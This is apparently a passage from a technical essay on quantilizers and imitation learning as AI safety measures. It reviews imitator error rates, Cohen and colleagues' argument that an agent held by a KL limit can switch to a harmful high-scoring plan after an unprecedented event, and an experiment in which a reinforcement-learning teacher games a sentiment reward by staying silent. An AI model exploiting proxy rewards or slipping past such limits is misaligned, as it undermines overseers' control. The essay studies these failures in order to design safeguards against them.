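4. Selection multiplies a probability by at most 1/q, so after selection these actions have a total probability of at most (1 − e^(−κ))/q.

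With κ = 0.02 nats, the imitator gives at most 2% of its probability to actions humans never take. At q = 0.1, those actions make up at most about 20% of the quantilizer's choices. When q is below about 0.02, the limit exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee. To guarantee that a 0.01-quantilizer takes such actions in at most one decision in a million, κ would have to be about 10⁻⁸ nats.

These are worst-case figures. Some of κ comes from the imitator getting the proportions of ordinary human actions slightly wrong, and many of the actions humans never take are harmless. But a designer cannot tell from κ alone how much of the divergence is dangerous.

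Long outputs make the limit much weaker. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the divergences of the tokens add up. An average error of 0.001 nats per token gives κ = 1 over 1,000 tokens. The imitator could then give up to 63% of its probability to texts that no human would write, and the limit after selection is uninformative for any q below 0.63. For example, the imitator would reach 63% if it had a one-in-a-thousand chance, at each token, of writing something no human would. Most such slips would be trivial, such as an odd choice of word, but the calculation doesn't rule out serious ones.

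Developers can't determine κ from the training loss either. That loss is the average of −log γ̂, which equals κ plus the inherent unpredictability of human behaviour. Since that unpredictability is unknown, κ could be 0.001 or 0.1 per token when the loss is 2 nats per token.

Training does help with the other half of a quantilizer's task, finding good actions. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies coverage, the probability that a model gives to high-quality responses, and shows that best-of-N needs good coverage to succeed. It finds that maximum likelihood training tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage improves faster than the training loss would suggest, without the same dependence on text length. In the running example, the imitator gives good actions a probability of 0.1, so 22 samples include at least one about 90% of the time. But safety also requires harmful actions to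 be unlikely enough, which good coverage does not ensure. The same imitator has an exploitable error with a probability of 0.001.

Finally, κ is an average over the situations in the training data. Suppose the imitator is perfect in 99% of them, but in the other 1% it gives half its probability to actions humans never take. The divergence is 0.69 nats in that 1% and zero elsewhere, so κ is only 0.007. Yet a quantilizer with q = 0.5 or less might choose an error every time it faces one of these unfamiliar situations. Situations that never occur in the data don't contribute to κ.

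### How much probability models give to errors

Chess is convenient for measuring imitator error because records of real games contain no illegal moves, so any probability an imitator gives to an illegal move is an error. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a model trained on 91 million games between people on the website Lichess. Allie gives illegal moves a total probability of 0.2%.

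Whether selection can exploit those errors depends on the proxy. If U counted captured pieces without checking the rules, illegal captures could score very well. They might make up as much as 2% of a 0.1-quantilizer's moves, and all of a 0.002-quantilizer's. If U gave illegal moves the lowest score, a quantilizer with any q below 0.998 would never play one.

Allie also gave illegal moves 0.2% of its probability in games made up of random legal moves, which look nothing like human play. Its most likely move was almost always legal in those games too, but it was illegal 3.4% of the time when the king was in check. A player in check must end the check, so most otherwise legal moves are illegal.

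*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) shows what happens when the training data has a gap at this point. In one experiment, a chess model's training on game records skipped every move made in check. When the model then faced a check, it gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check and 44% to legal moves. The moves that ignored the check would have been legal had the king been safe, so a proxy that overlooked the check might rate many of them highly.

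Once the researchers knew what data was missing, it was easy to replace. The probability of ignoring the check fell from 48% to 14% within eight training steps of restoring the data. A developer who did not know about the gap would have no reason to restore it.

General-purpose models also make illegal moves far more often in unfamiliar positions. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked several models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were well-known opening positions, a third came from playing random legal moves, and a third had pieces scattered over the board at random. The table gives the percentage of illegal moves for two models they tested in March 2026.

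| Model | Well-known positions | After random legal moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The figures do not measure imitation directly, because Pleiss and colleagues asked for strong moves, not human ones. They ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings and counted answers in faulty notation as illegal, including 14.4% of Claude's answers. Another model, GPT-5, made markedly fewer illegal moves when they gave it more time to reason. Still, an average mostly over familiar positions would badly underestimate the error rate in strange ones. Allie's steadier results after random moves suggest that a specialist model with enough data can avoid much of this increase in errors, at least when the positions still arise from legal play.

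Nobody knows the true probability that a human would write a given sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used a language model in place of humans. They trained other models on its output and compared their probabilities with the original model's, which could be computed exactly. The imitators gave too little probability to sentences from the original model, especially rare ones, and too much to sentences garbled by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens. Training on 30 million sentences instead of one million reduced the underestimation, but the improvement levelled off before the error disappeared.

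These models were small by today's standards, and the experiment measured the error in the probabilities they gave to individual sentences, not the total probability they gave to garbled text. But LeBrun and colleagues did show that accuracy on the training data is weak evidence of accuracy on rare outputs. One of their models matched the true probabilities of its training sentences almost perfectly but still underestimated those of new sentences.

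Falsehoods are more worrying than garbled text, because they can be fluent and persuasive. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can be expected to produce them even if its training data contains none. Suppose someone used the model's probabilities to sort valid statements from random invalid ones, and misclassified a fraction r of them. The model would then generate errors at a rate of at least about 2r, provided that it is well calibrated and there are many more invalid statements than valid ones.

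For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate is at least roughly the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. If the falsehoods also outranked everything else, an ε of this size would leave very little room for selection. The result applies to models that have just been trained on text, and further training can reduce the errors. A model that answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure avoids these errors but is no longer calibrated in the sense the proof requires.

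The most direct measurements of harmful outputs come from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email to obtain someone's banking details, to five openly available models whose developers had trained them to be safe. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table shows how many requests drew a harmful answer when each model gave one answer, always choosing the most likely next token, and how many drew at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000.

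| Model | One answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A trusted human would refuse these requests, so the harmful answers count as imitator errors. If the proxy rewarded compliance above everything else, best-of-10,000 with Llama-3.1-8B would return a harmful answer to about 74% of the requests. If it rewarded refusal, selection would remove nearly all the harmful answers. Because the requests were deliberately harmful, we can infer little from these figures about how often such errors would occur in ordinary work.

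Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate small error rates from fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand.

A designer could use such estimates to keep q well above ε. But innocently rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a value of q that is safe for one wording may be unsafe for another. The method also needs a judge that recognizes harm, and a designer with such a judge could discard the answers it flagged, leaving only the errors it missed.

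### Selecting before or after imitation

The calculations so far assume that developers train an imitator and then select among its outputs. They could instead select the best human records and train the imitator on those, as Carey did. In *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) developed a method of this kind for learning from recorded data. For each situation, they estimate how good the possible actions are, discard recorded actions below a chosen quantile, and train a model to imitate the rest. They consider this safer because the model has no incentive to choose actions outside the data.

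The definitions allow a direct comparison of the two orders, which neither paper makes. Let k be the average hidden cost of human actions and C the largest possible hidden cost. Let d be the total variation distance between a model and the distribution it learns from. Moving a share d of the probability to the worst possible actions adds at most d·C to the average cost. The average hidden cost is therefore at most

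- (k + d·C)/q for a system that imitates and then selects;
- k/q + d′·C for a system that selects and then imitates.

Only the first system multiplies the model's errors by up to 1/q, but the second system's model learns from only a fraction q of the records, so d′ is larger than d.

This difference depends on how quickly imitation error shrinks with more data. Suppose k = 0.001, C = 1,000, d = 0.00001 and q = 0.01. Imitating first gives a limit of 1.1. If the error falls with the square root of the amount of data, learning from a hundredth of the records makes the error ten times larger, and selecting first gives a limit of 0.2. If the error falls in direct proportion to the amount of data, it becomes a hundred times larger, and selecting first also gives a limit of 1.1, so it has no advantage.

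The order of selection and training also affects which errors survive, which the bounds don't show. A model trained on selected records can make low-scoring errors, and no later step removes them. Selecting last discards those errors but makes high-scoring ones more likely. Selecting first is therefore more attractive when harmful errors tend to score highly, and less so when most of them would rank near the bottom. Neither order removes harmful actions that trusted humans take and the proxy overrates, such as selling insurance against a market crash.

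Brandfonbrener and colleagues' performance guarantee accounts for the data that filtering discards. If imitation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, one of the penalties in the guarantee grows in proportion to 1/q^(3/2), where q is the fraction of the data they keep. Compared with keeping all the data, that penalty is about 32 times as large at q = 0.1 and 1,000 times as large at q = 0.01. They expect the guarantee to be too pessimistic, and filtering did improve performance on several simulated movement tasks. On one walking task, plain imitation scored 68.6 and their method scored 83.7.

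Results with real robots were less favourable. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) compared imitators trained on all recorded attempts at four tasks with imitators trained on only the best attempts. Keeping the top 90% slightly lowered the average score on every task. On the hardest task, picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, keeping only the top half lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.72. These differences were smaller than the variation in the scores, and most recorded attempts at the other three tasks were already good, so filtering had little room to help. The cuts were also mild compared with q = 0.01, which would have left about six attempts at the hardest task.

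## The strongest case for the argument: Bayesian imitators in unfamiliar situations

Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal learner leaves errors for an optimizer to exploit. Improving the imitators in those experiments, which had too little data, too little capacity or a gap in their training, might therefore not solve the problem. The reasoning behind the KL limit on Cohen and colleagues' agents is that the imitator is close to the human, so an agent that stays close to the imitator should be close to the human too.

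### Two small divergences and an infinite one

Proposition 1 of their paper shows that this reasoning fails. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. KL(agent‖human) can be infinite no matter how small KL(human‖imitator) and KL(agent‖imitator) are.

An example with two outcomes is enough to show it. Suppose the human never takes a certain harmful action, the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time, and the agent takes it 1% of the time. Otherwise all three do something harmless. Then:

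- KL(human‖imitator) is 0.005 nats;
- KL(agent‖imitator) is 0.002 nats;
- KL(agent‖human) is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the human never does.

Shrinking the two percentages together makes the first two divergences arbitrarily small, while the third stays infinite. Training reduces the first and the designer's limit controls the second, but nothing controls the third.

The agent in this example behaves exactly like a quantilizer with q = 0.5 whose proxy ranks the harmful action first. It doubles the imitator's probability of taking that action, as the 1/q cap allows.

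Proposition 1 only shows that the failure is possible. A good enough imitator might still give harmful actions so little probability that no agent could use them. Theorem 1 of the same paper explains why this is unlikely in unfamiliar situations.

### A twin for every hypothesis

The imitator in Theorem 1 is a mathematical ideal called Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that might be generating the human's actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. Whenever the human acts, the imitator multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program assigned to that action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

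The theorem is about unprecedented events, meaning conditions that a computer could check for and that have never yet held. Suppose all the records of trusted share traders come from days when the market index was below 10,000. The first close above 10,000 is then unprecedented, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts how the traders behave, and call it the original.
2. Write a twin that runs the original until the index first closes above 10,000. After that, the twin searches for a plan with nearly the highest possible U and follows it.
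3. The twin is longer than the original by the code that recognizes the event, computes U and tells the search when to stop, plus a fixed amount for joining the parts. Call this extra length n bits. It is the same for every original.
4. The twin's starting weight is therefore at least 2⁻ⁿ times the original's.
5. Before the event, the twin and the original make identical predictions, so each human action multiplies their weights by the same number. No amount of data from before the event can change the ratio between them.
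6. When the event occurs, the twins of all the programs together hold at least 2⁻ⁿ of the total weight, and they all follow the same near-optimal plan.
7. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2⁻ⁿ times the probability that the plan gives it. An agent that switches to the plan has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most n bits.

The n bits are the total for everything the agent does from then on. If n is 100 and the agent takes a million further actions, the average is 0.0001 bits per action. Nearly all of the bits come from the switch itself. Following the plan afterwards adds almost nothing, because the imitator now assigns high probability to the plan's actions.

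Cohen and colleagues bound the divergence by K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d bits, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x, E is the event, and d is a constant. The term u is the target value multiplied by the probability of the history so far, and it determines when the search stops. For a history containing a trillion bits of information, writing u to a few digits of precision takes roughly 60 bits. Multiplying the bound by 0.69 converts it to nats. The 2024 preprint divides by log 2 where the proof requires multiplying, so with natural logarithms the printed bound is true but looser than necessary.

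People would dismiss the twin as silly, since traders don't change character when an index passes a round number. The ideal imitator also gives it a low probability. If n were 100, a system that merely sampled from this imitator would follow a twin with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Almost all the danger here comes from the optimizer, which searches for the improbable behaviour because it scores well, whereas in the earlier example plain imitation was already dangerous because the imitator gave the harmful action x a probability of 1%.

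### Why more data barely helps

An agent can copy the imitator exactly until something unprecedented happens, then use its whole KL allowance to switch away from imitation. KL divergence adds up over time, but exact copying adds nothing to the total, so the full allowance is still available when the agent switches. This works whenever U does not depend on acting urgently.

More training data makes particular events familiar, but simple unprecedented events always remain. Proposition 2 bounds the number of bits needed to describe the simplest unprecedented event still to come. As the history grows, this number grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, including the logarithm of the history's length and the logarithm of that logarithm.

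The proof uses the fact that reaching time step T is always unprecedented the first time, and that some very large numbers have short descriptions. For example, 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion, but it can be specified by the exponent 40, which takes roughly ten bits plus a constant. The simplest unprecedented event might be extremely far off, but the agent does not need to wait for it. The next power of two always arrives by the time the number of steps has doubled, so an agent that has taken a trillion steps would wait at most another trillion.

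Doubling the training data would therefore make the imitator more accurate on average, but it wouldn't make the switch noticeably harder. The new data would do that only if it covered what the human does after the particular event the agent is waiting for.

### From KL limits to quantilizers

Theorem 1 is about KL limits, so applying it to quantilizers is an inference. The inference is short because the proof derives the KL bound from a bound on the density ratio. That bound means no course of action is more than 2ⁿ times as likely under the near-optimal plan as under the imitator.

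A quantilizer could select among whole policies, which are complete rules for how to act from now on, and rank them by expected proxy utility U. Predicting with a weighted average of programs is equivalent to picking one program at random, with probability equal to its weight, and following it. The imitator is therefore a distribution over policies, and the twins have at least 2⁻ⁿ of the probability. If q is 2⁻ⁿ or less, every policy the quantilizer keeps scores at least as well as the twins' plan. The quantilizer then reaches nearly the highest possible proxy utility, which makes it equivalent to a maximizer.

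But that value of q is tiny. If n is 100, q must be about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and no one could draw enough samples to select that strongly with best-of-n.

At values of q that a designer might actually choose, a quantilizer resists the twins much better than an agent with a KL limit. Suppose the twins hold exactly 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the weight, and compare two agents that may each depart from the imitator by 10 bits:

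- The agent with a KL limit of 10 bits can toss a biased coin when the event occurs, follow the near-optimal plan with a probability of 10%, and imitate otherwise. This costs at most 10% of 100 bits, so it stays within the limit.
- The quantilizer with q = 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, can multiply the twins' probability only by 1,024. It follows their plan with a probability of 2⁻⁹⁰, which is less than one in 10²⁷.

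Theorem 1 is therefore a bigger problem for KL limits than for quantilizers, which cap the density ratio. But the 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is only a guaranteed minimum, and other programs may also produce harmful behaviour that scores highly. A quantilizer offers no protection if their combined weight is close to q.

The comparison also assumes that the agent quantilizes once, over whole policies. Many practical systems would select one action or answer at a time, and the increases in probability from each selection can then compound. Suppose the near-optimal plan consists of 100 actions, and the imitator gives each a probability of one half given the earlier ones. The whole plan then has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 that ranks each of these actions first will take all of them with certainty. If the improbability lies entirely in the first action, the same quantilizer only doubles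 the plan's probability, to 2⁻⁹⁹. The designer of a system that selects action by action therefore needs to know how a harmful plan's improbability is spread over its steps.

Cohen and colleagues also found that limiting total variation distance works much worse than limiting KL divergence. Their Theorem 2 shows that an agent with a limit on total variation distance raises the probability only of actions that maximize expected U, even if the base is a perfect copy of the human. Moving 1% of the probability uses up the same amount of the limit whichever action receives it, so the agent puts all of it on the best-scoring action. In the trading example, a limit of 0.01 would let the agent flood the exchange with false orders 1% of the time, even if no trusted trader would do so. A finite KL limit relative to the true human distribution would forbid this, and so would a quantilizer.

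### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which had been trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent wrote the teacher's lines by adjusting Mixtral's probabilities for each next token. After each student reply, a small model called DistilBERT scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. A conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

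Developers often subtract from the reward a fixed penalty for each token's divergence from the base model. The researchers had trouble making this work. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty stopped mattering, or the penalty was so large that the agent learned nothing. They instead built a network whose total divergence per conversation could not exceed a set limit, which they raised gradually during training to 10 or 20 nats.

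The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing because a silent teacher usually got a silent student, and DistilBERT scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Rewards added up over the conversation, so shorter exchanges allowed a higher total. In 256 tokens, a teacher can earn at most about 5 points if an ordinary exchange takes 50 tokens, but about 16 by staying silent if an empty exchange takes 8. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent even switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges.

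Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty exchanges, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern added very little divergence. The agent limited to 10 nats could not make silence certain, but it used nearly all of them to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

The researchers ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four because its agent got much less reward than the others. They then used another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the less optimized teacher, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

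| Comparison | Less optimized teacher is better | Less optimized teacher is more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Retraining the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets halved the divergence allowed per token. The teacher was still silent about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. A larger part of a longer conversation comes after the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total divergence rather than divergence per token.

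The silence may be an imitator error, or Mixtral may have learned it accurately from its training text. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The researchers find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 such conversations in the training data. If they are right, the agent was further from the human writers than from the model that imitated them. But this is a guess about the data, and web text does contain broken transcripts, so Mixtral may have accurately learned some of the silence from those.

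The experiment used reinforcement learning, not quantilization. A quantilizer over whole conversations would have the same 10 nats of divergence at q of about 1 in 22,000, and 20 nats at about 1 in 485 million. At q = 0.01, the divergence would be only 4.6 nats. The results therefore suggest what very strong selection might do, but they don't show that a mild quantilizer would fall silent.

### How much of the theory applies to real systems

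The experiment illustrates every part of the argument behind Theorem 1 except the claim that near-optimal policies are simple. Silence was simple and probably close to the best strategy, but its simplicity did not follow from its being close to optimal.

That gap matters because no real imitator is a Solomonoff inductor. Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, and it penalizes programs for their length but not for their running time. A twin that searches through every possible plan is short to write but might take longer than the age of the universe to run. A real network cannot run that program, so it cannot favour the optimal plan just because a short program would find it. It can still favour simple patterns, such as mutual silence. For present systems, the theorem therefore seems more worrying as an explanation of how simple bad behaviour arises than as a prediction of near-perfect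 maximization.

Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction just formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should make people wary as real systems become more careful and open-minded. A later paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), cites research suggesting that deep neural networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction well. If so, the theorem may become more relevant as imitators improve, while most of the errors in the previous section should become rarer.

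The size of the bound also depends on the proxy. If U is a number the agent can observe, such as an account balance, the code for U is short. If U is a separate neural network with a billion parameters, K(U) could be billions of bits. The bound would then exceed any budget a designer would set, so the theorem would give no reason to expect trouble. A network might well have a simple weakness that an agent could exploit, as DistilBERT's scoring of silence shows, but the argument would then have to rest on that weakness, not the theorem.

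The harm in the experiment was also minor. A teacher who ignores a student is unhelpful, but a person could notice the problem and switch the system off. The experiment used one base model, one task and six agents, and its judge was a language model that is now several generations old.

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were reinforcement learners held close to a purely predictive model by a KL penalty, but that claim is now dated. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of an online textbook on training language models with human feedback, shows a run with the open model OLMo-2-7B in which the penalty is zero, and calls the resulting curves healthy. The reward in that run is verifiable (a program can check whether an answer is right), so there may be less proxy error to exploit. Developers who train without the penalty don't hold the model close to a predictive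 one, so the paper's criticism of KL penalties does not apply to them.

### Imitators that ask for help

The pessimistic imitator avoids the failure by deferring to the human when its hypotheses disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed it in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of the best-supported models of the human, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, and lets the human act with the remaining probability. As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. When the market index passes 10,000, a twin may give a high probability to false orders, but the true model gives them zero, so the imitator does too, and the disagreement only makes it more likely to defer to the human.

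A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every better-supported model. If the true model's starting weight is w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α is safer, but it also keeps more models in the set, so the models disagree more and the imitator asks for help more often.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the idea on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considered 531,441 models of the agent's choices, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. At one point, the best-supported model gave one recommendation a probability of 22% and another model in the set gave it 11%, so the imitator used 11%. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

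This was far better than the theory guarantees. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum over all time of the cubed probabilities of asking for help is finite, so requests eventually become rare. If all the models start with equal weight, the upper bound on this sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for the travel agency. The proof also assumes that the true model of the human is among those the imitator considers, which they concede is often unrealistic.

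Using this imitator as the base for a quantilizer would restore the human guarantee, provided the quantilizer treated asking for help as one of its options and did not rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1. If it ranked asking last, it would ask only when the probabilities of all the other actions added up to less than q.

No one knows how to build a practical version of this imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. They also expect a loss of ability, and hope for "decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best possible.

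*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a sampling method that a developer could run with existing models. The sampler picks one of k models at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give that output, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

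With s = 1, the chance of returning a given output in any one round equals the lowest probability that any model gives it, much as in the pessimistic imitator, so the chance over R rounds is at most R times that probability. Suppose that, for every harmful output, at least one model gives it no more probability than the trusted humans would. A quantilizer based on this sampler would then have an average hidden cost of at most R/q times the human average, even if no one knew which model was right about which output. However, models trained on similar text may share errors, and agreement among them would not protect against those errors.

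Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use caution about hypotheses differently. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, they search for hypotheses that are both plausible and cautious, with the aim of building guardrails for AI agents. They leave open the problem of how to turn the theory into practical guardrails.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent doesn't use an imitator. It maximizes expected reward but hands control to a trusted mentor when the reward it expects falls too low. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. The argument about twins now helps the designer, because for any simple event that has never happened, some hypotheses predict that the reward will be −L forever after it happens, and no past data can rule them out.

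If L is a million, hypotheses with a combined weight of two in a million are enough to lower the expected reward to −1, at which point a mentor takes over. An agent that has learned to expect good rewards therefore avoids causing simple unprecedented events. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes a given event before one of its mentors has. They also prove that the agent performs at least as well as its best mentor on all but a vanishing share of steps.

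The agent is impossible to compute exactly, and the paper reports no experiments. The agent avoids helpful novelties as well as harmful ones, and it might build a successor that lacks the safeguard. The required L doubles with every extra bit needed to describe the event. For an event that takes 100 bits, L would have to be at least about 10³⁰, and the paper's upper limit on how often the agent defers to a mentor for safety grows in proportion to L. Precisely describing the catastrophes designers most want to prevent would probably take far more than 100 bits, although a simpler event that always precedes them, such as the agent's first use of a forbidden system, could serve as a warning.

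## Whether mild selection still limits the damage

The 1/q cap still applies when the imitator γ̂ makes harmful, high-scoring errors. A q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as γ̂ to make any of these errors, whereas a maximizer always takes the action with the highest proxy score, however little probability γ̂ gives it.

The cap is most reassuring when q is well above the error mass ε, because exploitable errors make up at most ε/q of the quantilizer's actions. With ε = 0.00001 and q = 0.1, at least 99.99% of its actions are not exploitable errors and come from the best-scoring tenth of what the imitator would have done anyway. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can at most double the imitator's average hidden harm, so someone comfortable running the imitator by itself has little more to fear from the quantilizer.

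Mild selection also gives much of the benefit. The table shows how much a quantilizer gains if the proxy scores of the imitator's actions follow a bell curve.

| q | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the imitator's | Most that an error's probability can grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 times |
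| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10,000 times |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.0001 only slightly more than doubles the gain in score, but it can make errors up to a thousand times more common, so a designer has good reason to stop lowering q early.

This reply does not restore the human guarantee, because the cap is relative to γ̂, but it does refute the claim that imitator errors turn every quantilizer into a maximizer. How much protection the cap offers in practice depends on how small q has to be for the system to be useful and on how many times the system selects.

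### How small q has to be

The bell curve is a favourable case because above-average actions are common, but the Sudoku imitator succeeds only once in a million attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer built on it would therefore succeed at most once in 100,000. Reliable success would require a q of about one in a million, which is not mild.

Suppose the imitator gives good actions a total probability of g and exploitable errors a total probability of ε. Suppose also that the errors score higher than the good actions, and that all other actions are useless and score lower. The best q is g + ε, which gives the quantilizer a g/(g + ε) chance of taking a good action. A larger q lets in useless actions, and a smaller q removes good actions before it removes any errors.

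If g and ε are both one in a million, the quantilizer is at least as likely to do harm as to do something good, whatever the value of q. If g is 0.1 and ε is still one in a million, it can do something good 99.999% of the time. So for safety, the error mass has to be small compared with the probability of success, and a weak imitator can fail to meet this requirement even if it makes very few harmful errors. A designer could improve the ratio by training a more capable imitator, or by asking people to demonstrate methods that the machine can copy, such as a systematic search through the possible grids.

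A commenter in an online discussion of imitation and alignment thought quantilization was safe when it produced a slightly lucky version of a human. The commenter warned that selecting too hard would instead produce an unaligned intelligence that happens to act by picking human-like behaviours that serve its purposes.

The value of q specifies how lucky "slightly lucky" is. Someone who makes ten decisions a day does as well as a 0.1-quantilizer about once a day, and as well as a one-in-a-million quantilizer about once in 270 years. Colleagues have seen many decisions of the first kind and know roughly what their consequences are, but nobody has a track record for the second kind.

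Developers may also find it hard to keep selection mild. In a discussion of a related proposal, another commenter noted that developers will always be tempted to optimize a little more. Each step brings some gain and little extra damage, so they may notice they have gone too far only afterwards. The reply was that developers would be less tempted to adjust a value of q derived from theory than one chosen by hand. That may help, but with a learned imitator the derivation would need an estimate of ε, and developers who want a smaller q could argue for a lower estimate.

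### When selections compound

The 1/q cap covers one selection, but most useful systems make many. Taylor illustrated the difference with two games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base distribution is uniform. An agent with q = 1/8 can select in two ways:

- *Separately.* It draws each number from the top eighth, between 0.875 and 1.
- *As a pair.* It ranks pairs of numbers by their sum and draws from the top eighth of pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5.

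Suppose all the harm comes from pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 attempts. The agent that selects pairs produces one once in 8 attempts, 8 times as often as the base distribution. The agent that selects each number separately produces one every time, 64 times as often as the base distribution.

Making k separate selections can make a particular sequence of actions (1/q)^k times as likely. Twenty selections at q = 0.5 can make it about a million times as likely, though each one looks very mild. This is why the commenter who approved of slightly lucky imitation added that "too hard" might not be very hard at all for a system that selects step by step.

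The factor is a worst case, and it applies to harms that depend on a combination of actions. If the decisions are independent and each does its own harm, the harms add up, and the total is at most 1/q times what the base would have caused, however many decisions there are. The danger of repetition therefore depends largely on whether harms add up in this way.

It is hard to be sure that harms add up. Imagine an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with a base distribution that does each half the time. Another computer records a 1 for every sale and a 0 for every purchase, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the AI's trades happened to spell out the code of a dangerous AI, the outcome would be catastrophic, even though the base makes each of those trades half the time. If harms did add up, this AI would be at most twice as harmful as the base.

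A quantilizer that ranked each trade by its own profit would not tend to write that program. The example shows only that the assumption can fail badly. A learned imitator is more likely to fail in a more ordinary way. One small error can lead to a situation that is rare in the human data, where the imitator makes more errors, and the quantilizer then has more errors to select from.

Even when harms add up, the cap limits their rate, not their total number. A system that errs in 0.01% of its decisions will make about ten errors in 100,000 decisions. That is tolerable if people can undo each error, but not if one of them is irreversible.

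### Selecting whole plans

The natural remedy is to rank complete plans and select once, so that the 1/q cap covers everything the system does. In Taylor's example, this lowers the average total from 1.875 to 1.67, compared with 1 for no selection. But separate selection has a much looser cap, a factor of 64. If the designer accepts that same factor and selects from the top 1/64 of pairs, the average total is 1.882, slightly higher than with separate selection. For a given worst case, selecting whole plans therefore scores at least as well as selecting separately.

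Twenty separate choices between two samples require 40 samples in all, while selecting equally strongly among whole plans would require about a million complete plans.

The designer also has to score each plan before anyone carries it out, which requires a good prediction of how the world will respond. A fixed list of actions cannot adapt to surprises, so the designer has to rank policies instead. For environments with finitely many states, one theoretical analysis gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing there is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. However, the analysis assumes that the hidden penalty adds up from step to step, which the trading example calls into question.

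Long plans also give the imitator more chances to make a mistake, even when the quantilizer selects whole plans to keep the cap from compounding. If the imitator makes an exploitable error in one step out of 10,000, about 9.5% of its 1,000-step plans contain at least one. If those plans score highest, a quantilizer with q below 0.095 selects only from them.

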